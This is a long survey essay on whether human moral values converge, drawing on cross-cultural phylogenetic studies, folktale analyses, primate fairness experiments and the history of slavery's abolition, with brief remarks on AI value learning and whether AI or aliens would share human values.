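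Austronesian languages are spoken from Madagascar to Easter Island, and their family tree covers many societies that differ in religion and politics. For any two traits, such as a belief and a complex political system, a society can have neither, only the first, only the second, or both. Researchers use a computer to estimate how often societies moved from one of these states to another along the branches of the tree. They then compare two models. In one, a society's chance of becoming politically complex is the same whether or not it has the belief, and in the other the chance can differ. The estimates also show which trait tended to come first.

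According to Nautilus, 37 of the 96 cultures in the study believed in some form of supernatural punishment, not necessarily by a supreme god, and 22 had high political complexity. Only six had moralising high gods. Watts and colleagues found that the broader belief in supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity, while high gods tended to come after it. So high gods can't have started the rise of complexity in these societies, though fear of punishment by lesser spirits might have helped. The finding about high gods depends on only six cultures, and because most of them are in Southeast Asia, they may represent fewer than six separate adoptions.

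Some of these reconstructions can be checked against archaeology. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes a study that used the Austronesian tree to infer that speakers of Proto-Oceanic, the ancestor of many Pacific languages, had no political organisation above the local community. Archaeologists have found only small settlements from that period, which is consistent with the inference. The method can also identify a shared origin. *Pulotu* (Watts, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015), a paper about a database of Austronesian religions, inferred that the earliest Austronesian culture already practised headhunting. If so, later headhunters on different islands may have inherited the practice rather than invented it separately.

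The method's weakness is that people can borrow a belief without borrowing a language. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* reports that ancestor worship and belief in high gods fitted the family tree worst of all the traits it examined, with roughly ten times as many changes as a perfect fit would need. An earlier study of African societies had also found that belief in high gods was only weakly related to language, but another, of Bantu and Austronesian societies, found that the belief changed slowly. The tree alone can't always show whether a trait scattered across it arose many times, which would be convergence, or spread from neighbour to neighbour.

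### One origin or many

These methods all need variation, and the seven rules hardly vary. Suppose the ban on stealing from one's own group arose only once, in an African population from which all living people descend, and every society since has kept it. We would find the ban everywhere today, just as we would if 60 societies had each invented it. Because its presence everywhere is about equally probable either way, it favours neither explanation, like the two villages' ban on taking fish from traps. We would also expect to find the ban everywhere through shared insight, if it is morally correct and people can tell.

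Universality counts against the idea that people kept these rules out of habit alone. Suppose a useless custom has one chance in a thousand of dying out in each generation. It then has about a 14 percent chance of surviving 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, in any one line of descent, and a negligible chance of surviving in all of 60 lines that separated early. Something other than habit must have preserved the rules. Their usefulness could have done so, but so could inherited feelings, such as love for one's children or anger at being robbed, that lead each new generation to the same rule.

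Curry and colleagues describe morality as "a collection of biological and cultural solutions," and the psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, complains that their theory doesn't specify which parts are innate and which are learned. That is the most important thing to know for the question of convergence. If the rules are mostly innate, natural selection produced them in ancestors that all 60 societies share. Common pressure would then explain why the rules exist, but the 60 societies would count as only one case of evidence that separate groups reach the same values.

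The fish example gives a small reason to suspect this kind of inheritance. In that simple game, the opposite rule, by which the catcher always hands the fish to the newcomer, would work just as well. If societies had invented their property rules separately, guided only by the game, we might expect some of them to have chosen it. But respect for the holder is recorded in 54 of the 60 societies. Many animals also respect prior possession, so humans may have started with the habit. Another possible explanation is that real disputes differ from the game, because whoever is holding something is usually better placed to defend it.

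### Markets and morality in 943 groups

A better test is to compare societies whose moral rules differ. If moral rules are solutions to local problems, they should change when the problems change. An inheritance common to all humans can't explain why two neighbouring peoples have different rules.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, compared 943 pre-industrial groups in this way. People who trade with strangers need to trust them, while people who work mostly with relatives can rely on family loyalty. If morality adapts to the kind of cooperation people depend on, societies with more trade should care more about universalist values such as fairness and tolerance, which apply to everyone, and relatively less about loyalty to family and homeland.

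Nobody surveyed these peoples about their values, so Enke used their folktales. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson, and recorded which groups had them. Enke took 30 words such as "trade," "money" and "profit," and measured the importance of markets to a group by the share of those words whose concepts appeared in its tales. He used similar word lists to measure helpfulness, trust, universalist values and the emotions of guilt, shame and anger. A group with more recorded tales will score higher on nearly everything, so he adjusted for the number of motifs.

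All four measures rose with the importance of markets. A group in which markets were one standard deviation more important scored, on average, 0.29 standard deviations higher on helpfulness, 0.41 on trust, 0.40 on universalism and 0.44 on moral emotions. These are modest relationships, and markets explain only a small part of the differences between groups. But the link remained when Enke compared groups within the same present-day country, and when he compared only groups living less than 100 kilometres apart, which are likely to share much of their history and surroundings. General modernisation doesn't seem to explain the link either, since groups whose tales had more mentions of schools and teachers scored lower on universalism.

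Enke's groups came from 75 language subfamilies. To deal with Galton's problem, he treated groups in the same subfamily as possibly related when he calculated the margins of error. This guards against overconfidence, but it doesn't show which values a group inherited.

Causation could also run the other way, because trusting peoples may trade more. Enke therefore looked at two geographic features that encourage trade and that a people's values are unlikely to have caused. These were closeness to ancient trade routes and the variety of ecological zones nearby, since people in different zones have different goods to exchange. Trade predicted from geography was also associated with more universalist values, which is his main evidence that markets change morality, though he calls it tentative.

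For universalism, the estimates based on geography are three to four times as large as the ordinary ones. This may only mean that folktales are a noisy measure of trade, since noise weakens an ordinary estimate more than one that relies on geography. It could also mean that geography affected values in some other way. Enke took his measure of trade routes from research on the spread of Islam, and merchants carried religions and stories as well as goods. The result was similar with ecological variety alone, but traders bring their stories to any landscape that attracts them. So part of the agreement among trading peoples could be transmission. Even so, Enke's comparison tests the effect of common pressure in a way that a list of universal rules can't, because it could have found no link between trade and values.

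Folktales have problems of their own. As Enke notes, his word counts can't tell a story that praises generosity from one that mocks it.

### What the seven categories hide

The most serious objection to the claim of seven universal rules is that each category is broad enough to cover opposite values. The instructions for readers list both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise under reciprocity, so a society of avengers and a society of forgivers would get the same mark. An earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite found that societies were divided on revenge, with 90 of 168 regarding vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate. The fairness category includes both equal shares and shares in proportion to effort. In another of the published comments, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work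 as the other. The player who worked harder thought a proportional split was fairer, and the other preferred an equal one.

Curry and colleagues concede much of this. They found considerable variation in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. They recorded only whether a rule was present, and couldn't measure how strongly people held it or what they did when two rules conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first. Their findings therefore show only the weakest kind of agreement, about which things matter, and leave open how societies rank those things and trade them off.

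Even people who share a tradition can disagree about trade-offs. The philosopher David Wong points out that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought a son should follow what is right rather than his father. The 60-society study would have counted both as approving of family loyalty. Curry and colleagues reply that their theory predicts such differences, because societies that depend more on one kind of cooperation should give more weight to the matching rule. That prediction is reasonable and fits Enke's results, but the 60-society study didn't test it.

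Other critics object that much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation. Bloom mentions the treatment of the dead and sexual behaviour, about which he thinks no culture is indifferent, and Smith and Kurzban mention the Hindu ban on killing cows. Curry and colleagues reply that people may regard cows as family or as symbols of their group, and they explain sexual morality in terms of cooperation under each of their seven categories. Some of these explanations may be right, but if a theory can explain almost any rule after the fact, explaining these rules is weak evidence for it. The prediction that no society would condemn the seven behaviours was riskier and deserves more credit.

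The archive's descriptions of societies may also not be independent of each other, even if the societies themselves were. Most of the ethnographers had similar training, and the archive's indexers worked from a definition of ethics that listed loyalty, courage and respect for parents as examples, so a reader who looks under that heading will tend to find those virtues. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, adds that databases of this kind suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether ready-made moral categories cover the concerns of non-Western societies, and starts from lists of acts that those societies believed the gods would punish.

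Ethnographers' shared training may have influenced the words they chose, but it's unlikely to have made them all overlook a society that despised courage or loyalty. Many anthropologists would have been pleased to report one. In 1947 the board of the American Anthropological Association declared that what one people holds to be a human right another may regard as antisocial.

### Intentions in ten societies

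Researchers can avoid relying on old ethnographies by asking people in different places the same questions. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, did this in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and in two Western communities, one urban and one rural. Participants heard short stories about harms such as theft, battery and poisoning a well, and judged how bad the act was. The person acted intentionally in some versions and accidentally in others.

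People in all ten societies took intentions or circumstances into account to some degree when judging an act, Medical Xpress (2016) reported, but the two Western groups gave them more weight than the others did. In some cases people judged accidental and deliberate acts equally harshly. Intentions mattered least in rural Fiji, and ProSocial World connects this with a reluctance to discuss what other people are thinking, which anthropologists have described in several Pacific societies. It also suggests that intentions may count for less where a whole family is held responsible for what its members do, or where accusing someone of bad intentions can set off a cycle of violence. Those would be common pressures too, but they would make societies' moral judgments diverge.

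People who disregard intentions in a particular case may still understand them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy villagers expected incest to bring disaster even when the couple didn't know they were related, and thought the whole community had to repair the damage. Yet the same villagers readily distinguished deliberate from accidental wrongdoing when discussing other offences, and even when discussing who was to blame for incest. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts. Different societies may share the ability to weigh intentions but disagree about when to use it.

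Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* that people judged the same wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local leader approved of it. Urban Americans did this at least as much as people in several of the small-scale societies.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the heavy weight that industrial societies give to intentions may be a fairly recent cultural development and not part of human nature. Someone who had surveyed only Europe and North America might have thought this emphasis was universal, although those societies inherited much of their law and religion from the same sources.

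## Fairness and cooperation in other animals

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive bees. Worker bees kill or drive out their brothers, the drones, and Darwin thought unmarried women raised this way would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. He believed that any sufficiently intelligent social animal would develop a conscience, but that what the animal considered right would depend on how it lived.

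This *contingency argument* implies that people share many values because they all live in roughly the same way, and that a species with another way of life might not share them. The case for common pressure starts from problems that nearly all social animals face, such as when to help relatives and how to divide what they gain by working together. Bees, like humans, help their relatives. But drones, the workers' brothers, eat the colony's food and do no work, so getting rid of them in autumn leaves more for the rest of the family. Bees and humans could therefore share a general tendency to help relatives but differ completely on how to treat brothers.

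### Placing a trait on the family tree

Biologists use family trees of species to decide between inheritance and separate evolution, much as anthropologists use family trees of languages. They count the changes each explanation needs. Birds and mammals both feed their young. Lizards, turtles and crocodiles mostly don't, although all three are more closely related to birds than mammals are. If the common ancestor of all these animals fed its young, the habit must have disappeared at least three times. If the ancestor didn't, the habit only had to appear twice, once in birds and once in mammals, so separate evolution is the simpler explanation.

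The count assumes that animals gain a trait about as easily as they lose it, which often isn't true. The result also depends on how we describe the trait, as it did with Pax6 and the eye. Mammals and birds probably evolved parental care separately but used some of the same inherited parts. For example, oxytocin, a hormone that helps mammals bond with their young, has a close counterpart in birds.

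Returning favours also appears in scattered branches of the evolutionary tree. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates that have fed them before, including some that aren't relatives. Male chimpanzees form long-term partnerships, and Brosnan and de Waal (2014) cite DNA evidence in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* that most of these partners aren't kin either. Bats and apes are only distantly related, and few of the mammals between them on the tree do anything similar, so it's unlikely that both inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. But a bat could share blood without caring whether the exchange was fair, so researchers who want to know whether animals object to unfairness have to test how they react to unequal treatment.

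### Cucumbers and grapes

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five female brown capuchins, a South American monkey. Two monkeys sat side by side, and an experimenter gave each one a token, then some food when the monkey handed the token back. Capuchins will eat cucumber but much prefer grapes. The subject always received cucumber, and the tests differed only in what happened to the grapes. Each test had two sessions of 25 trials. Duncan's *Yerkes study* (2003), a report from the researchers' university, gives the share of exchanges the subjects completed.

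| Test | What happened to the grapes | Exchanges completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | No grapes, and the partner also got cucumber | 95% |
| Inequity | The partner got them for the same work | 60% |
| Effort control | The partner got them for less work | 20% |
| Food control | Nobody got them | 55% |

In the other exchanges, the monkey kept the token or refused the cucumber, sometimes by throwing it at the experimenter.

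The food control is a problem for the idea that the monkeys objected to unfairness. The experimenter put the grape where the partner normally sat, but no partner was there to get it, so no monkey was treated unfairly. According to *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008), the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out that the monkeys refused at least as often in this test (49 percent of the time, by his figures) as when a partner received the grape (43 percent).

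Brosnan and de Waal replied in 2004 that the averages hid opposite trends. Over the trials, refusals became more common when a partner received the grape and less common when the grape was only visible. This difference was statistically significant in a new analysis but not in their original one. The reply is reasonable, but a pattern that depends on a second analysis of five animals needs to be replicated in other animals.

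The anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected that a monkey who refuses cucumber makes the inequality worse, since she gets nothing and her partner keeps the grape. In the *ultimatum game*, the usual test of fairness in people, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the proposal, which restores equality by leaving both with nothing. But people also reject unfair offers when only they lose money, about half as often as in the ultimatum game, so Henrich's objection would apply to people too.

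Fletcher avoided the problem by letting seven male capuchins choose between two drawers. One gave a piece of food to each monkey, and the other gave one piece to the chooser and three to his partner. The males chose the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was present, and at about the chance rate when alone. Six of the seven showed this preference, but only one monkey's result was statistically significant on its own. A dislike of inequality would explain their choices, but so would rivalry, because the equal drawer also gave the partner less.

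### Which species object

By 2014, experimenters had reported objections to unequal rewards in chimpanzees, bonobos, macaques and capuchins, but not in orangutans, squirrel monkeys, owl monkeys or marmosets. A later test found none in gorillas either. Squirrel monkeys are closely related to capuchins, and gorillas to chimpanzees and humans. If we count humans among the species that object, three separate origins would explain the pattern, while inheritance from a single ancestor would require the trait to have been lost four or five times.

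Brosnan and de Waal think the species that object to getting less than a partner are those whose members hunt or form alliances with animals that are neither relatives nor mates. In these species, an animal that notices it is getting less can look for a better partner. Dogs, which descend from pack hunters, and crows also objected in experiments. In *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017) tested kea, parrots that live in groups but don't seem to cooperate in the wild, and the kea didn't object. Worker bees can't choose their partners, so on this theory they have no need to compare rewards, and Darwin's bees would have no sense of a fair share.

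If this is right, fairness is a good example of common pressure. But Brosnan and de Waal also say the emotions behind human fairness are rooted in our primate background, which is a claim about shared origin. Both claims can be true if the emotions are old and several species separately began using them to compare rewards.

The theory leaves some room to explain away failed predictions. Marmosets cooperate closely in raising their young, and when they didn't object to unequal rewards, Brosnan and de Waal suggested that they had too much to lose by changing partners. In another experiment, marmosets did object.

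The observations are also less settled than an argument from the family tree requires. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies of chimpanzees. One found an objection to inequality, one found it only in males, one only in females, and three didn't find it. If chimpanzees and capuchins don't object to inequality, most of the pattern disappears.

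The capuchin results are just as mixed. Schweinfurth and Call (2021), in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, found ten sets of results from token exchanges, five positive and five negative, and noticed that the results tended to depend on the laboratory. Capuchins at two research centres in Georgia objected to unequal rewards in token exchanges, while those at an Italian centre didn't object in any of three tasks. Experiments at one laboratory often share animals and routines, so treating them as independent is a version of Galton's problem.

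Feeding may be part of the explanation. Schweinfurth and Call found that monkeys were more likely to object if they had access to food before or after the test than if the experimenters had temporarily limited it. A hungry monkey might dislike inequality as much as a well-fed one but be less willing to give up cucumber over it.

### Unfairness or disappointment

A monkey may also refuse cucumber because it has seen a grape and hoped to get it, whether or not another monkey gets the grape. Ritov and colleagues tested this explanation with the original data from 23 of the 30 suitable studies, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. They estimated how much each circumstance changed the odds of a refusal, allowing the effect to differ between species, studies and individual animals. The table shows their estimates as multiples of the odds, where 1 means no effect.

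| Comparison | Odds of refusal multiplied by | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| A partner does better, against all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food is on show, against no better food | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| A partner does better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

An animal that normally refuses 10 percent of the time would refuse about 16 percent of the time when it could see better food. Whether a partner got the better food made no measurable difference. In comparable experiments, people do respond to a partner's better treatment in addition to their own disappointment.

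The results are evidence against a large effect shared by all these species, but smaller effects remain possible. For capuchins alone, the range in the last comparison is 0.86 to 2.29, so unfairness might still double their odds of refusing. Ritov and colleagues planned only the first comparison before they collected the data. They also left out dogs, because most experiments with dogs count how many commands an animal obeys before it gives up, which isn't comparable with accepting or refusing a reward. The seven missing studies probably matter less, since only one of them reported an objection to inequality.

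Less than five months later, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, reported the opposite for bonobos. They combined their token exchanges with those from an earlier study, for a total of nine bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. The better food was visible in both conditions, so seeing it can't explain the difference.

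In a second experiment, either a person or a machine handed out the food. An animal might be disappointed in a person who could have been more generous, but presumably not in a machine. Chimpanzees in an earlier version of this experiment refused food more often when a person handed it out, whether or not a partner was present, which suggests disappointment in the person. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave better food to a partner, as we would expect if they objected to the inequality itself.

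But when a person handed out the food, the bonobos didn't refuse more often if a partner got a better reward, although they had in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only six bonobos took part, and only three were tested with the machine. The result is a good reason to study more bonobos, but it can't show that fairness evolved separately in many lineages.

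### The same behaviour for different reasons

Even if animals react to what a partner gets, they may not value fairness as people do. In one version of the ultimatum game, chimpanzees chose an equal split more often when their partner had to agree to it than when the partner had no say. Brosnan and de Waal suggest that animals in this position equalise rewards to prevent a protest that might end the cooperation. A chimpanzee that did so would be like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation. Another study, however, found that chimpanzees offered their partners the smallest share they could.

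People also object to unfairness when they have nothing to gain or lose, such as when one stranger cheats another. Brosnan and de Waal accept that experiments on rewards can't show whether an animal has such an impartial ideal of fairness. An animal can dislike getting less than its neighbour without thinking that anyone ought to get an equal share.

### Values inherited from early mammals

The evidence for a shared source is stronger for basic emotions than for fairness. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They wanted a starting point for AI systems that learn human values by observing people, since a system that starts with a rough idea of those values should need fewer examples.

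For the mammalian part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems shared by mammals: seeking (the urge to explore), rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Panksepp and Biven trace these systems largely to circuits beneath the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which is especially large in humans. The panic and grief system, for example, makes young animals distressed when they are separated from their caregivers, and it involves several of the same brain regions in different species.

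Separate lineages might each have evolved distress at separation because it keeps infants close to their mothers. They are less likely to have each evolved the same circuits for it, so the match in brain regions points to a common ancestor. If Sarma and Hay are right, the attachment that rats, dogs and humans feel to their young has a shared origin, and thousands of mammal species count as only one independent case. Birds, which probably began feeding their young separately, may be another.

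Sarma and Hay's proposal organises existing research, and they don't measure how much of human values each part explains. A shared set of emotions also wouldn't settle trade-offs, such as how much danger a parent should face to save a child.

### What other evolved minds might value

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that evolution on another planet probably wouldn't repeat the body plans of Earth's animals but might well produce minds again. Complex brains seem to have evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as bees, and in octopuses and their relatives. But Powell is mainly concerned with perception and thought, and three lineages that can all perceive and learn may still want different things. To extend his argument to values, we would need separate lineages that came to care about the same things. Parental care is a fairly good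 candidate, but the evidence on fairness is too weak.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, are more doubtful that other minds would share our values. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that kindness came from shortcuts in how the human brain evolved. Our ancestors needed to predict friends and rivals, and the easiest way was to model other people's brains with their own. The feelings they imagined weren't fully separate from their own, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a general goodwill, because our ancestors weren't yet clever enough to handle these relationships by explicit reasoning.

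Aliens that became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved instincts that track exact degrees of kinship, and might form all their other alliances by deliberate agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this history as a guess, and part of it favours convergence. Any animal that evolves among its own kind has neighbours whose brains resemble its own, so an alien species could take the same shortcut to empathy. An AI that starts with a very different kind of mind can't model people this way, and they think universal kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI. Their argument about evolved minds depends mostly on the claim that attachment to particular individuals became concern for everyone only because of unusual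 circumstances.

Studying our close relatives can't reveal much about how unusual those circumstances were. Captive bonobos sometimes share food with outsiders, but they and humans may have inherited this generosity from a common ancestor. Humans aren't a fair sample either, because only a species with moral ideas would ask how common they are. Concern for outsiders in a more distant lineage, such as elephants or crows, would be better evidence that it can evolve more than once.

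We can predict a species' values more safely if we know how it lives. Intelligent aliens that raised helpless young would probably care about those young. If they also depended on partners they could replace, they would have a reason to notice who got more. But we couldn't tell from either fact whether they cared about anyone outside their own group.

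## The spread of liberal values since the eighteenth century

In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and today no country's law permits it. Over the same period, most governments stopped using torture to investigate crimes, women gained the vote almost everywhere that holds elections, and conquest became much less admired. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that the best explanation is that people discovered moral truths. If he is right, the changes are a very large case of shared insight. But the countries were in contact while they changed, so they may not have reached these values independently.

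### Huemer's argument

By liberalism, Huemer means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless coercion and violence. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Over several centuries, societies across the world have become more liberal on many issues.
2. Neither genes nor chance changes in culture can explain this.
3. If liberal values are correct and people can sometimes recognise moral truths, it is what we would expect.
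4. The trend is therefore evidence that liberal values are correct and that people can know it.

To support the first premise, he points out that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval courts could execute people for gossip or stealing cabbages. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are.

The second premise is easy to defend against a genetic explanation, because the changes happened too fast. Racial attitudes, for example, didn't shift in the 1960s because racists began having fewer children. A cultural explanation is harder to rule out, and Huemer accepts that most people today think slavery is wrong because someone taught them so. But he asks why so many cultures changed in the same way. The changes fit together, they have gone in one direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly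 every society. Local events can explain each one, as when Abraham Lincoln freed slaves to help win a war, but Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if every country had its own local reasons for moving in the same direction.

To support the third premise, he describes how moral insight could change a society. Most people absorb the values around them, but a few are less biased and understand slightly more. They persuade others, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. John Locke, for example, defended religious toleration but wouldn't extend it to atheists, and later reformers did. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate in this way, and slavery is seriously unjust, people will probably come to see that it is unjust and then abolish it.

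### Where the argument assumes independence

How unlikely the coincidence is depends on how many of the cases are independent, as in Galton's problem with marriage customs. Huemer charts the dates of abolition in 49 countries. Suppose local events gave each country an even chance of abolishing slavery. If the countries acted independently, the probability that all 49 would abolish it is about 1 in 560 trillion. But if only the first country's decision was left to chance, and the others were certain to follow its example or give in to its pressure, the probability is one half.

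The issues weren't independent of each other either. Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton met in 1840 at an anti-slavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. Eight years later they helped to organise the Seneca Falls convention, which demanded votes for American women. Huemer rightly treats the coherence of liberal values as a sign that the changes weren't random, but coherence also makes it easier for one reform to lead to the next.

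He compares morality with science, where societies tend to accept the same theories "once they are exposed" to them and to the evidence. His explanation therefore includes transmission between societies, but it also requires correct moral ideas to have some advantage in spreading because they are correct. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* raises a problem for a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Smith. Moral views can converge through causes unrelated to reasoning, so a realist (someone who believes in objective moral truths) needs separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons. Abolition is a good place to look for such evidence, because historians know a lot about who influenced whom.

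### From Quaker meetings to British warships

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote to their fellow Quakers to ask how anyone could reconcile slavery with the Golden Rule. The Quakers took decades to agree. In 1758 their main meeting in Philadelphia began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it decided to expel those who kept them.

Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic exchanged letters and pamphlets, so historians can trace how opposition to slavery spread from one person to the next. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, wrote against the slave trade. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a recent Cambridge graduate, used one of Benezet's books for a prize essay, and what he learned turned him into a campaigner. Two years later he helped found the London committee that led the campaign against the trade. Nine of its twelve founders were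 Quakers. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament, which banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire, with £20 million in compensation for slave owners.

Britain then pressed other states to end the slave trade. It paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties against the trade, and its navy captured slave ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize and burn slave ships, and Brazil's parliament passed an effective ban on slave imports the same year. In 1851 the navy bombarded Lagos and installed a king who agreed to end the trade there.

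Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people's moral views will eventually agree, lists these abolitions among moral changes made under pressure. It also lists the Mormon Church's ban on polygamy in 1890, which followed intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People can therefore come to believe sincerely in a rule that their community first accepted under threat, and a survey of present-day beliefs wouldn't reveal how the rule began.

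### Whether abolition had to happen

Objections to slavery are much older than the campaign. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned slave-owning in the fourth century, and plenty of eighteenth-century Britons disliked slavery without doing anything about it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that some of them began to act in the 1780s largely because of the American Revolution. During the war, British and American writers accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and slavery. After Britain lost, many Britons worried about their nation's character, and opposing the slave trade became a way to earn moral credit. On this account, the movement depended on a political crisis that might not have happened. If Britain had kept its American colonies, the Caribbean planters would also have had the slaveholders of Virginia and the Carolinas as allies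 within the empire.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was contingent, and that a world with modern technology could have kept slavery. Forethought's essay on convergence, which he co-wrote, extends the point to liberal values in general. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian.

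The main alternative explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations declined and its manufacturers no longer needed them. If so, abolition would be a case of common pressure, since other industrial countries could have reached it for the same reason. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. These figures count heavily against the idea that Britain abolished slavery to save money, though its industrial wealth may have made the cost easier to bear.

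Enslaved people also fought for abolition. In 1791 they rose against their owners in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Two years later, French officials who needed the rebels as allies abolished slavery there, and in 1794 the government in Paris extended abolition to the other colonies. Napoleon reversed this policy in 1802, but his army lost in Saint-Domingue, and Haiti became independent without slavery. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation.

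Slave rebellions are the best reason to doubt that abolition depended entirely on a few Quakers and one war. Wherever slavery existed, enslaved people had a strong reason to resist it. But people can want their own freedom without believing that nobody should be a slave. Jamaica's Maroons, whose communities were founded by people who had escaped slavery, signed a treaty in 1739 that required them to return new runaways.

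### What would count as an independent abolition

An independent abolition would be a lasting end to slavery in a society whose reformers hadn't learned from abolitionists elsewhere and whose government wasn't under foreign pressure. It would be evidence of shared insight only if the reformers had also acted for moral reasons, and stronger evidence if they had acted against their own interests. Several restrictions on slavery meet some of these conditions.

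| Case | What changed | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China, AD 9 | The emperor Wang Mang banned the trade in slaves | The ban lasted about three years |
| Japan, 1587–1590 | The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi banned the sale of people | He was partly trying to stop foreign traders from taking Japanese people abroad, and bonded labour continued |
| Korea, 1801 | The government freed most of its own slaves | It wanted more taxpayers, and private owners kept their slaves for decades |
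| Denmark, 1792 | The king announced a ban on the slave trade from 1803 | His ministers expected Britain to ban the trade soon |
| Saint-Domingue, 1793 | A rebellion led to abolition | Ideas from the French Revolution also influenced events |

The Quakers clearly had no influence on the Chinese, Japanese and Korean measures. Wang Mang's is the most interesting because he gave a moral reason, complaining that slave markets penned human beings alongside cattle and horses. Yet he also enslaved people as a punishment, and none of the three measures ended slavery altogether.

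As with the camera eye, whether opposition to slavery is a case of convergence depends on what we count. Several societies seem to have separately come to think that there is something wrong with selling people like animals. This is some evidence for shared insight, though inherited sympathy might produce the same thought. The complete and lasting abolition of slavery looks more like something that a few connected movements around the Atlantic began and that then spread by persuasion and force.

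The history also weakens Huemer's first premise. North-western Europeans had largely given up slavery at home by the end of the Middle Ages, but their merchants then helped build an Atlantic trade that carried more than 12 million Africans into slavery. Forethought lists possible examples of moral decline today, including mass imprisonment and factory farms, which slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. It adds that people who grew up with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress.

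### Wealth as a common cause

A single cause could have made many countries more liberal on many issues without imitation or moral insight. According to the *modernisation hypothesis*, economic development is such a cause, because people care less about tradition and obedience and more about individual freedom as they become richer and more secure.

Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, tested whether economic development is linked to changes in values. They used three waves of the World Values Survey, which covered 65 societies with 75 percent of the world's population. Development was associated with a shift away from absolute rules and towards more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory values. But a society's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist heritage continued to influence its values. Members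 of different religions within a country differed much less than people in different countries did. Inglehart and Baker conclude that schools and mass media pass on a national culture, so their results reflect both the common pressure of economic development and the transmission of culture.

Huemer doubts that wealth explains the trend, because the rich aristocrats of the past were rarely liberal and he sees no reason why evolution would have made liberal values depend on wealth. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Testing Moral Progress* that nobody can yet fully explain how genes and circumstances together produce values, so the missing explanation isn't a special problem for the wealth theory. He suggests that industrial peoples are returning to the values of foragers as they grow richer.

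Other critics also prefer explanations without objective moral truths. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that the spread of liberal values fits better with there being no such truths. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer accepts that there has been moral progress but attributes it to cultural evolution, in which societies keep and build on practices that earlier generations developed.

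### Moving in the same direction and moving closer together

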